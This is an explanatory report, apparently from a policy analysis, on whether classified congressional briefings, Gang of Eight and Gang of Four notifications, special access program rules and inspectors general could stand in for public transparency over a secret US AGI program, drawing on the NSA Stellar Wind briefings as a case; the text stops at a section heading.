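# Classified congressional briefings and inspectors general as substitutes for public transparency over a secret AGI program

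## Why a government might build AGI in secret, and who would be allowed to know

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. A secret AGI program is a government-run or government-backed effort to build one that keeps its existence, scale or results classified. If the United States had such a program, the public could not follow it through scientific papers, press releases or open hearings. The public would depend on cleared overseers, people outside the program's chain of command who may lawfully see its classified information so they can check its work. They include a few congressional leaders, the members of the two congressional intelligence committees, the inspectors general who audit and investigate federal agencies from within, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

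Congress and successive presidents built these channels over several decades, mainly for espionage, covert operations and weapons, and a government AGI project would inherit them.

### How classification works

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set out the basic rules for classification. An authorized official assigns information one of three levels, according to the harm its release would probably do: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must concern one of several listed subjects, including military plans, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters that bear on national security. The government must also own it, control it, or have had it produced. A private company's research therefore cannot be classified merely because it is dangerous, but it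 can be if the company does the work under a government contract.

The rule for information about nuclear weapons is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "Restricted Data" as soon as it exists, even if no official has classified it.

A security clearance is a finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with information up to a certain level. To see a particular document, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", which means that someone in the executive branch has decided they require that specific information for an authorized government task. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Russian submarines has no right to open Top Secret files on a cyber operation.

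Agencies narrow access further for their most sensitive work. A compartment is a subdivision of classified information open only to people on an access list, and having a clearance is not enough. Officials "read in" new people by telling them what the compartment covers and having them sign a further agreement. A special access program (SAP) restricts access to a whole program in the same way, with stricter rules than its classification level requires. Unless the president authorizes others, only six officials and their principal deputies may create one: the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the attorney general, and the director of national intelligence. They are supposed to keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Some SAPs are "unacknowledged", meaning the government keeps their existence secret, so people who are not on the list do not know to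 ask about them.

Members of Congress are eligible to see classified information because of their office, without a background investigation, but they must still have a need to know. Executive officials hold the information, so in practice they decide which members hear about a particular compartmented program and which are told nothing, within limits that Congress has written into law.

The same order bars officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law or to spare an agency embarrassment. That rule has little effect unless somebody outside the program can see the records and object. Members of the public cannot, because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts properly classified ones.

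### The case for secrecy

An AGI developer has two things worth stealing, the model's weights and the methods used to build it. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they contain the system's abilities. A thief who copies the file that stores them gets the finished system without paying for the training. An employee can memorize some of the methods and take them elsewhere.

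Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made theft one of the main concerns of "Situational Awareness", a long essay he published in June 2024. In a passage that appears in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he warned that without stronger barriers American developers would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily check the forecast, because neither a successful spy nor an embarrassed victim has much reason to announce the theft.

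Aschenbrenner also expected the state to take over. In his own summary, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 because, he argued, no startup can handle superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He expected the final stage of the race to take place in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building the government has approved for its most closely held intelligence. He had by then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial stake in how quickly the field moved.

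In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay as of May 2026 and found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts were on track, but most of the political prescriptions had not been carried out. The leading AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Dubach considers the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

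The most official call for a government project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. Its definition of AGI is loose because it covers both systems that match humans in every cognitive domain and systems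 that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

The Commission's recommendation covers money and industrial priority but does not mention secrecy, although its comparison to the Manhattan Project raises the issue. The managers of that project, which built the atomic bomb, hid its purpose from nearly all of Congress. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the rest to the executive branch. Those remaining decisions would include how much to classify and who gets access. If Congress adopted the recommendation as written, it would leave much of that choice to the officials its own overseers are meant to check.

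The comparison has since spread. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, partly because companies can release powerful AI models to the public, which doesn't happen with nuclear weapons. She lists fears that follow from release, including biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Those fears are another argument for secrecy, which could keep a capable system or the recipe for it from people who would misuse it.

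A more concrete proposal came in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a House member's proposed addition to the annual defense bill, would have the Pentagon "assess the value of creating a centralized, highly secure" project, under its own leadership, to develop AGI. The assessment would cover the chain of command, the size and location of the site, the staff, and measures against Chinese espionage. The Pentagon would also prepare ways to protect weights and the "core insights" behind advanced systems, and would consider borrowing from the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data. If the government fully applied that approach to AI, some research could be classified from the moment it was created, as nuclear weapon designs are. Annual reports on the work would go to the House and Senate armed services committees, with a classified annex on China.

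These arguments support different amounts of secrecy. To stop theft, a program has to keep its weights, code and methods secret, but it could still publish its budget, its legal basis and a summary of its safety tests. It could also admit that a dangerous system exists while keeping that system away from criminals. Rivalry with China supports more secrecy, because China might speed up if it learned that the program exists or how far it has come. A compartment can cover all of this, so the budget can end up secret because the weights need to be.

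### What the government has confirmed

As of December 2026, the United States government had not publicly confirmed any program of its own to build AGI. This is weak evidence that none exists, since an unacknowledged program would leave the same public record as no program.

The body whose name sounds most like an AGI program is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. But Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to do the same. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) reports that its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer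 and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026).

The Force's job is to coordinate. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it will not be a research laboratory and that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. Counted from the announcement, that deadline falls at the start of February 2027. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which will be its main point of contact with the Force and will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal groups and others who misuse AI, according to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Bracewell.

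As director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton is one of the six officials who may create a special access program. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he has called superintelligence a "national security issue" and argued against a pause in its development. If he or his colleagues learned of a secret AGI program, they would do so as the president's subordinates. They could advise the president about it, but they would not be an outside check.

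The intelligence agencies are acquiring the means to use the strongest AI models. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for the advanced chips that spy agencies need to make full use of the latest models (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, also has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing companies' models. According to DiMolfetta (2026), a top NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part in the program.

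None of this amounts to an AGI program. Agencies can use such chips to run models that companies have already trained, and the purchase was reportedly for using models, not building them. The public knows about the $9 billion because current and former officials described a secret request to reporters.

### The substitution claim

Defenders of a secret program can reply that review by cleared overseers can replace public disclosure, an argument this report calls the substitution claim. Public disclosure here means the release of information to anyone, whether by publication, declassification, open hearing or leak. The claim is reasonable because voters already delegate most supervision of government, and a representative can learn a secret on their behalf without revealing it to Beijing. It is easy to accept for operational details, since few people think voters need an informant's name to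 judge the CIA.

The idea that classified briefings and inspectors general can substitute for public disclosure is harder to accept for a whole program. Disclosure serves at least four purposes, and the substitutes should be tested against each, since they may serve one and fail another.

One purpose of public transparency is to expose wrongdoing. When a program is public, anyone who knows part of the story, such as an employee, a supplier or someone the program has harmed, can recognize what it means, and nobody has to know beforehand where to look. A cleared overseer starts with what the program hands over and whatever complaints arrive. To substitute for public transparency here, the overseer must be able to discover misconduct that the program has not reported. That requires at least knowing that the program exists and being able to demand its records and question its staff.

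Disclosure also exposes technical claims to people who can check them. The China commission published its recommendation and the transcripts of its hearings. On the day of release, The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication, objected that the call for an AGI race rested on "threadbare evidence". Readers could compare the objection with the evidence and judge for themselves. In a compartmented program, only people on the access list could do this. An AGI program would also make claims far harder to judge than a policy recommendation, such as the claim that a system will not act against its operators. Classified oversight can replace public scrutiny of such claims only if some overseer has the expertise, time and access to find a mistake in them.

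Oversight also has to force correction, because knowing about a problem does not fix it. After public disclosure, people who were harmed can sue, the press can keep asking questions, and a majority of Congress can openly vote to cut off funding. Overseers who have promised secrecy can object in a closed room or write a classified letter, and a committee can try to withhold funds without telling most members why. Whether these measures can replace public transparency depends on what happens when the executive branch hears the objection and continues anyway.

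The last job is obtaining consent. American nuclear policy shows that consent can coexist with a great deal of secrecy. The war plans are secret, but the public knows that the president alone can order a launch. Gibbons notes that most Americans tell pollsters they are not comfortable with this arrangement and that members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit it. Voters and legislators can argue about who should decide because the government does not hide who decides. An AGI program would raise similar questions about whether to build the system, who would control it, and how much risk to accept. Leaders cleared to know about a secret program cannot put those questions to their constituents. Private briefings could be compatible with public consent only if voters knew, at least in outline, which decisions they had left to others.

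## What the law requires Congress to be told about a secret program

Congress has written several rules for secret programs, but no general one. It wrote them at different times and for different parts of the government, and each requires officials to inform a different group of members. Which rule would apply to a secret AGI program depends on which agency runs it, where the money comes from and what officials decide to call it. Most of these rules are in Title 10 (armed forces) and Title 50 (war and national defense) of the U.S. Code.

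### Covert action

The best-known rule applies to covert action. Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines this as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government intends to hide its role. Before an agency takes covert action, the president must issue a finding, normally in writing, that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.

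The president normally reports the finding to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence before the action begins. If extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit access, the president may instead report it to the "Gang of Eight": the four party leaders of the House and Senate, and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. The president must give those eight people written reasons for the restriction, and must tell the other committee members that a finding exists and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days, and every 180 days after that while access stays restricted, the president must either open the finding to the full committees or explain in writing why the restriction must continue.

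A research program inside the United States probably falls outside the definition of covert action, even if the government hides all of it. The test is the activity's purpose, and training a model in Texas changes nothing in another country until somebody uses the model. A lawyer could argue that the government would be building AGI to get ahead of China, and that the balance of power with China is a military condition abroad. But the same argument would make every secret bomber program a covert action, and Congress wrote separate rules for secret weapons. The definition also excludes traditional military activities, administrative activities and traditional work to keep government programs secure, so an agency would have several grounds for concluding that it needs no presidential finding.

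If the CIA used the finished AGI to sabotage a foreign data center and hid the American role, it would need a finding. The president must also notify Congress of any significant new undertaking under an existing finding, and one factor in deciding what counts as significant is whether the work needs wider authority for "research, development, or operations". This requirement could cover development work done for an operation the president had already approved. A program that only builds and tests models could run for years without a finding, and no statute would require anyone to brief the Gang of Eight during that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that the eight also receive briefings on some very sensitive intelligence activities that are not covert actions, but no statute provides for that.

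### "Fully and currently informed"

A broader duty applies to intelligence work in general. Under section 3091 of Title 50, the president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Section 3092 puts a matching duty on the director of national intelligence and the head of every department involved in intelligence. That duty also covers work that others do "for or on behalf of" an agency, so hiring a contractor does not avoid it. If either committee asks for information about an activity, including its legal basis, the agency must provide it. The committees cannot veto an activity, however, because section 3091 does not require their approval.

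Whether this duty would reach an AGI program depends on the meaning of "intelligence activities". Under Section 3091, the term includes covert action and financial intelligence, but that doesn't settle whether it also includes training a general-purpose AI system. The National Security Agency would clearly be conducting an intelligence activity if it trained a model to read intercepted messages. But if a Pentagon research office trained a model for everything from logistics to weapons design, the department could argue that this was military research and that it had no duty to inform the intelligence committees.

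The duty in section 3092 is also qualified, since agencies must inform the committees only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting intelligence sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". According to PolicyRisk's summary of section 3091, officials may not refuse the committees information by claiming that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. Together, the two provisions mean that officials can't treat the committees as unauthorized recipients, but can still argue about how much to tell them, when, and how many members should hear it. One result is the "Gang of Four" briefing, in which an agency speaks only to the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service found no basis for this practice in statute or in either committee's rules, but reports that the committees have accepted it.

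Under an internal directive from 2017, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, each intelligence agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, then generally has 14 days to notify the committees. The directive's examples include significant activities that the president or the National Security Council has specifically ordered, which would probably describe an AGI program at an intelligence agency. But the 14 days start only when the agency makes a final decision that the activity is reportable, so an agency that has not yet made that decision has not missed the deadline.

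Congress has tightened the rules for the intelligence agencies' most restricted work, which they run as "controlled access programs", their counterpart to special access programs. Section 3091a, added to the U.S. Code in 2022, requires the director of national intelligence to brief the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers and the four party leaders on every such program at least twice a year. Any of them can also request a briefing at another time. PolicyRisk adds that no money from the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, may go to such a program until the required notice has gone out, and that each agency must report its active and closed compartments every year. The list of compartments matters because an agency could otherwise place an AGI effort inside an older program that the committees already knew about.

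### Special access programs at the Pentagon

If the Defense Department ran the project, as Representative Harrigan's amendment contemplated, the main rule would be section 119 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 1987 and amended in 1990 to add a waiting period. Under the section, the department may not start a special access program until it has notified the "defense committees" and 30 days have passed. Those are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber and the appropriations subcommittees on defense. The section sets no minimum content for this notice.

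The section also requires two much more specific annual reports. One, due each March, lists every SAP in the president's budget with a brief description, main milestones, past costs, and expected costs for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. The other, due each February, gives the justification for each new program and identifies existing technologies that resemble it. For an AGI program, that would mean naming the closest commercial models, which would give a committee some idea of whether the government was ahead of the companies.

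The two SAP reports are no longer mandatory. A defense act of 2016, reprinted in the notes to section 111 of Title 10 in the U.S. Code, ended a long list of recurring Pentagon reports after December 31, 2021, including both SAP reports. Congress later kept some of the others but not these, and the text of section 119 that the Government Publishing Office issued in August 2025 still notes their termination. A House committee report on a later round of cuts, reproduced by Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, called the effort "streamlining" and argued that some reports cost more than they were worth. The Pentagon may still send the SAP reports out of habit or because a committee insists. Congress could also have revived them in a classified document, so outsiders can't be sure what the committees now receive.

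Even when the reports were compulsory, the secretary of defense could omit information from them. Section 119 allows the secretary, case by case, to waive any requirement to include information if including it would harm national security. A program that the Pentagon keeps out of the normal reports this way is a waived SAP. The secretary must then give the missing information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. Counting the subcommittees, there are six such panels, so the secretary must tell 12 people, or fewer if someone holds two of the posts.

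The waiver does not extend to the 30-day notice before a program starts, so on a plain reading the full committees must still learn that a waived SAP exists. Congress never said what the notice must contain, so it is unclear how much else they learn. The end of the annual reports has also made it unclear whether the Pentagon must still brief even the 12 chairs and ranking members. That duty arises when the secretary waives part of a report, and if the law requires no report, there is nothing to waive.

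In 2021 Congress barred the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction, including new ones (PolicyRisk summarizes the rule). But the Pentagon also runs programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", extra secrecy rules for programs that are not SAPs. For these programs, the U.S. Code (2020) let the secretary skip the 30-day wait if waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and instead notify the committees within 10 days after starting.

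### The Energy Department and everyone else

The Energy Department could also plausibly house an AGI program because its national laboratories already run large supercomputers and protect nuclear secrets. Its weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, are part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* requires the NNSA's head to send the congressional defense committees a yearly report on its SAPs, with much the same cost figures as the Pentagon's old report.

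Section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code covers the rest of the Energy Department and most other civilian departments. It requires reports to a wider audience, made up of the congressional leadership, the authorizing and appropriations committees that handle the department, and the main oversight committee in each chamber. It has the same 30-day wait as the Pentagon's rule. Department heads can waive reporting requirements, but they must then give the omitted information to the committees that would have received the report, so an Energy Department waiver does little to shrink the audience.

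Section 3348 applies only to programs that a department head establishes as special access programs (SAPs) under the president's executive order on classification. The Atomic Energy Act separately protects nuclear Restricted Data. If Congress extended that kind of protection to AI research, the Energy Department might be able to keep an AGI program secret without designating it a SAP, and section 3348 would not then require a separate notice.

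In March 2022 Congress added a catch-all rule, Section 3348a of the U.S. Code. It covers any SAP or "similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government", including one the president orders, unless another SAP or intelligence rule already governs the agency that runs it. A secret project run out of the White House would probably fall under this section. The agency has to notify the four party leaders, wait 30 days, and brief them before it spends anything. The section contains no waiver. It gives committees no role, so the four leaders would be the only members of Congress with a legal right to hear about the program.

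### Classified annexes

Members learn from notices that a program exists, but the program also needs money. Congress usually funds secret work through classified annexes to the annual defense and intelligence authorization acts, which set policy and spending limits, and to the appropriations acts, which supply the money. The public act gives totals or broad categories, and the annex contains the amounts for particular programs and the committees' instructions about them. A member can vote for the act without knowing which programs its annex funds.

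A classified annex can have legal force if the act adopts it. When Congress created the National Imagery and Mapping Agency in 1996, the public law transferred people, property and money to it from Pentagon units named only in the classified annex. Congress could establish an AGI project in much the same way, using general wording in the public law and putting the details in a classified annex.

The annex also helps intelligence agencies meet a legal condition for spending money. Section 3094 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code generally allows an intelligence agency to spend appropriated funds on an activity only if Congress specifically authorized them for it. That usually means the agency named the activity and the amount in a formal budget request, and Congress then authorized and appropriated the money. An agency can move funds from a different activity to meet a higher-priority need, but it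 has to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees. It can't spend money on an activity Congress refused to fund, or on a covert action without a presidential finding.

### One program, four legal routes

Suppose the government wants to start a secret AGI program costing $10 billion a year on October 1, 2027, the first day of the 2028 fiscal year. Each row of the table shows the same work under a different legal form.

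| Legal form | Who must hear of it | When and in what form | Who may hear nothing | If officials stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pentagon SAP | The armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, with their defense subcommittees | By the end of August 2027, in no fixed form | The intelligence committees, the party leaders and all other members | The program cannot lawfully start, but the statute sets no penalty |
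| Waived Pentagon SAP | The same committees for the bare notice, and up to 12 chairs and ranking members for the details | Notice by the end of August 2027. The statute sets no date or form for the details | The same people, plus ordinary committee members as far as the details go | As for an ordinary SAP |
| Controlled access program at an intelligence agency | The intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders | Notice before spending National Intelligence Program money, then briefings at least twice a year | The armed services committees and all other members | Spending on the program is unlawful, but the statute sets no penalty |
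| Private company with government help and no classified contract | Nobody, in most cases | No deadline | All of Congress | No consequence, since officials owed no notice |

The table assumes that agencies follow the statutes as written and that the Pentagon still uses the waiver procedure. In practice, an agency might tell more people to build support for its budget, or might persuade the committees to accept a Gang of Four briefing.

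If the program were run as an ordinary special access program, it would be hard to hide from the defense committees for long, because they would have to approve $10 billion for it every year. If the Pentagon still prepared the old annual report, the program's entry would show $50 billion over the budget year and the following four. The intelligence committees would have no right to be notified. They might hear of the program informally, since House and Senate rules reserve some of their seats for members of the defense committees, but those members could not necessarily share what they knew.

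Congress would still have to appropriate money for a program covered by a waiver. Committee members could see that a large sum was going to something, but only their leaders would know what it was. The other members would have to rely on their leaders' judgment when they voted, and the leaders could not explain the program to them.

The intelligence route would give the fullest briefings, to people used to secrets. But it would leave out the armed services committees, whose members would have the best reason to ask how the military planned to use the system. The executive branch first decides which label fits. The Congressional Research Service records Congress's past concern that the military overused the label "operational preparation of the environment", a term for groundwork before a mission, for activities that then escaped the intelligence committees' oversight.

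The private route would require the least disclosure to Congress. A company could pay the $10 billion a year itself while the government supplied land, electricity, priority access to chips and advice on stopping spies. Officials could not classify research that the government neither owned nor controlled, so there would be no SAP to report. The company could still keep its results secret as trade secrets.

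A few kinds of help would trigger a notice to Congress. Under section 3095 of Title 50, an intelligence agency's transfer of defense equipment or services worth more than $1 million to an outside recipient generally counts as a significant intelligence activity, which the agency must report to the intelligence committees. Transfers to other federal agencies and under several ordinary procurement and property laws are exempt, as long as they have no link to an intelligence activity. An agency would also have to inform the committees if the company were doing intelligence work on its behalf. Congress would learn of help that needed a new appropriation or a change in the law, but it could approve that help without learning what the company had built.

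### What happens if nobody tells Congress

None of the reporting rules in sections 119, 3092, 3093, 3348 and 3348a carries a fine or a prison term for an official who fails to report. Instead, they restrict what agencies may do until they report. The Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has given notice and waited 30 days, and agencies under section 3348a may not spend money until they have briefed the party leaders.

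An official who broke a spending ban could also be violating the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending money Congress has not made available and makes willful violations a crime. Whether the Act applies would depend on the ban, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. A senator or representative who learned of the omission would have difficulty suing, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual legislators generally lack standing to sue over an injury to Congress as an institution.

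That leaves Congress's own powers, chiefly to issue subpoenas and to refuse next year's money. Refusing money could be decisive for a program that depends on appropriations, once enough members knew what they were refusing to fund. If a company were spending $10 billion of its own, the refusal would cut off only the help the government provides.

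## Briefings limited to eight congressional leaders

Congress cannot refuse to fund a program its members don't know about, and the law lets a president tell just eight members about the most sensitive covert actions. Building AGI probably would not count as covert action, so this rule might never apply to the program itself, but presidents have also used small briefings for other kinds of secrets. The briefings on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001 are unusually well documented.

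### From the finding to the briefing

The president normally signs a finding before the operation begins. In an emergency, the president may approve the operation before there is a written finding, but officials must record the decision at the time and put it in a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an operation retroactively or authorize anyone to violate the Constitution or a federal statute.

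The president may brief only the Gang of Eight when "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make it essential. Congress did not define those words. A Congressional Research Service memorandum, *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming 2006), concluded that the president appears to have sole discretion over when they apply.

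If the president limits notice to the eight leaders, the two committee chairs receive signed copies of the finding and the written reasons for the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that a president can also tell nobody beforehand, because the statute acknowledges a constitutional power to withhold notice. The president must fully inform both committees, including all their members, "in a timely fashion" afterwards. In 1991 lawmakers said "timely" meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that standard but reserved the right to wait longer on constitutional grounds.

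The briefing is usually a conversation. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that members who attend "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the committee, also complained that he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert to restricted briefings, according to *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012).

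Most of these limits don't come from the statute. Rollins and Lange found no provision that restricts committee leaders from sharing what they hear with the other members. The procedure's sponsors expected the eight to decide when to tell the full committees and the committees to write rules for doing so. The Congressional Research Service found no such rules in either committee. Members who took part said the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures did exist.

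Both committees have a rule entitling every member to see the papers and other material the committee receives. But if officials give a briefing aloud and nobody may write it down, the committee receives no paper for the other members to read.

### What a member who objects can do

Like the full committees, the eight cannot veto an operation, a limit that Senator Howard Baker insisted on when Congress wrote the procedure. Members can object in the briefing or to the president. An administration might hesitate to proceed over the objections of senior leaders from both parties.

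Withholding money is a slower way for the eight leaders to oppose an operation. The CIA generally pays for a new covert action from a contingency reserve, which it can spend without asking Congress again, but it usually needs Congress to refill the reserve every year. The eight could urge the intelligence committees to refuse, but they would have to tell the committees about the operation.

Public disclosure has the same difficulty. Each chamber has a process for its intelligence committee to release classified information that it thinks the public should have, but the committee must decide to do so, and most of its members would not know what there was to release. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could reveal the secret on the Senate floor, though the Senate could punish the senator for it. Apart from a private complaint, each of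 these steps requires the member to tell someone the president chose to leave out.

### How eight became the number

Congress created the Gang of Eight in 1980, after President Carter kept the intelligence committees from learning of a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The mission failed that April, and some of the rescuers died when a helicopter hit a refueling plane. Carter had feared leaks, and his CIA director briefed the committees only afterwards. Most members reportedly sympathized with Carter, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, did not. He suggested that future presidents tell a group of five or seven, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

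Later that year Congress settled on eight leaders. It meant the procedure to give some members access to secrets that presidents might otherwise have shared with no one. Critics now object that presidents use it to withhold information that the full committees ought to hear.

Congress revisited the rule after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. The lawmakers who negotiated the 1991 intelligence act wrote in their report that limited notice was for a covert action "of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know of it. They expected the executive branch to let just as few of its own people know. Neither expectation is in the statute, so neither binds a president. As Cumming reads it, the act itself did confine Gang of Eight notice to covert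 actions, and officials had to notify the committees of other intelligence activities.

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to stop the president from deciding which of its members were briefed. Its bill would have required officials to brief all committee members unless the committee itself decided otherwise. The Obama White House threatened a veto and appealed to "a long tradition spanning decades of comity" between the branches. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, pointed out that the tradition went back only to 1980.

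The House accepted the Senate's milder changes, which became law in 2010. Presidents already had to give reasons for limiting notice, and the act required them to put those reasons in writing. They also had to give the eight leaders written notice of significant changes to an operation. The act introduced the 180-day review and the general description for other committee members, who before then might not have known that anything was being withheld from them.

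Outsiders cannot tell how faithfully presidents have followed these rules. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service listed questions that the historical record left unanswered, including whether presidents had used limited notice only for covert actions, whether they had given their reasons for it, and whether the eight leaders had ever decided to tell the full committees.

### The Gang of Four

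Agencies often brief only the Gang of Four on sensitive activities, mostly intelligence collection, that are not covert actions. This custom is older than the intelligence committees, which the Senate set up in 1976 and the House in 1977. Before then, officials gave quick oral accounts to a few senior members and one or two of their staff. No statute creates the custom, so an agency that uses it does not need a presidential determination, written reasons or a review after 180 days.

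Birch Bayh accepted limited briefings. He recalled that President Carter sometimes told him things that Carter would not tell the whole committee. Bayh and Barry Goldwater, the senior Republican, kept some of these to themselves and shared others with their colleagues. Some operations were not reported even to Bayh.

Intelligence chiefs have defended the practice only narrowly. Before he became director of national intelligence in 2010, James Clapper told senators that the law allowed some latitude over how to bring very sensitive matters to the committees, but not over whether to do so. He thought briefings should be limited only in "the most exceptional circumstances". Some critics consider the practice unlawful, and Rollins and Lange note signs that committee leaders have occasionally resisted it.

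### Stellar Wind

The NSA program was code-named Stellar Wind. On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the agency to intercept, without court approval, calls and emails entering or leaving the United States when it reasonably believed that a party was linked to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires a special court to approve wiretaps inside the country. The agency also collected records of phone and internet traffic in bulk.

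Much of what the public knows about the briefings comes from a 2009 review by the inspectors general of five agencies. The Justice Department's inspector general released part of the classified version only after the New York Times sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

NSA director Michael Hayden wanted to inform Congress early. A 2009 draft report by the agency's inspector general recounts that he told Vice President Dick Cheney he worried about the program's politics but not its legality. After some hesitation, the White House let him brief a few members. Meanwhile, Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had written to the agency on October 11 asking for briefings and questioning the president's authority to wiretap, according to USA Today's *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006).

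The first briefing took place on October 25, three weeks after the program began. Hayden and White House officials briefed the Gang of Four, who were then Pelosi, Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, without the party leaders present.

Hayden could clear his own staff for the program, but he needed White House approval to clear a member of Congress. More than 190 people had access within 30 days, and more than 500 did by June 2002. By then, the documented briefings had reached six members of Congress, the original four and the two leaders of the Senate subcommittee that handles defense spending. By the time the program ended in early 2007, the NSA had cleared 3,033 people, including 60 from Congress. The executive branch had given access to far more people than the small circle lawmakers had described in 1991. It's hard to see why briefing the rest of the two intelligence committees,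 about 30 people, would have endangered a secret that agencies had already shared with 500.

### Rockefeller's letter

Hayden and the CIA director briefed the four committee leaders again on July 17, 2003. Afterwards Jay Rockefeller, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate committee, wrote to Cheney by hand. He wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities", according to OODA Loop's *Democrats Say They Never OK'd Wiretapping*, and reminded Cheney that he himself was neither a technician nor a lawyer. The security rules kept him from consulting either. Even an expert would have had trouble examining the legal argument, since Cheney's counsel had refused to show the Justice Department's opinion to the NSA's general counsel and had only read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line.

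Rockefeller put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms, so he would have proof of sending it. A timeline by EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the reporter James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

Rockefeller also wrote that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to search huge stores of personal data for signs of terrorism, and had deepened his worries about where the administration was heading. Because that project was public, senators could debate it and vote on it. On July 18, the day after he wrote, the Senate voted unanimously to block its funding, according to the chronology in emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing* (2007). Rockefeller could not tell most of his colleagues that the NSA was running a program that reminded him of the one they had voted against.

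Rockefeller published the letter in December 2005, after the press had exposed the surveillance, and UPI (2005) described it as written proof of his early concerns. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that senators have real tools for exercising power over the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have asked to see Bush, or tried to persuade Roberts and the two House leaders to object with him. But all four lawmakers depended on the same briefers, and none could have an outside lawyer check what they heard.

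### The dispute of March 2004

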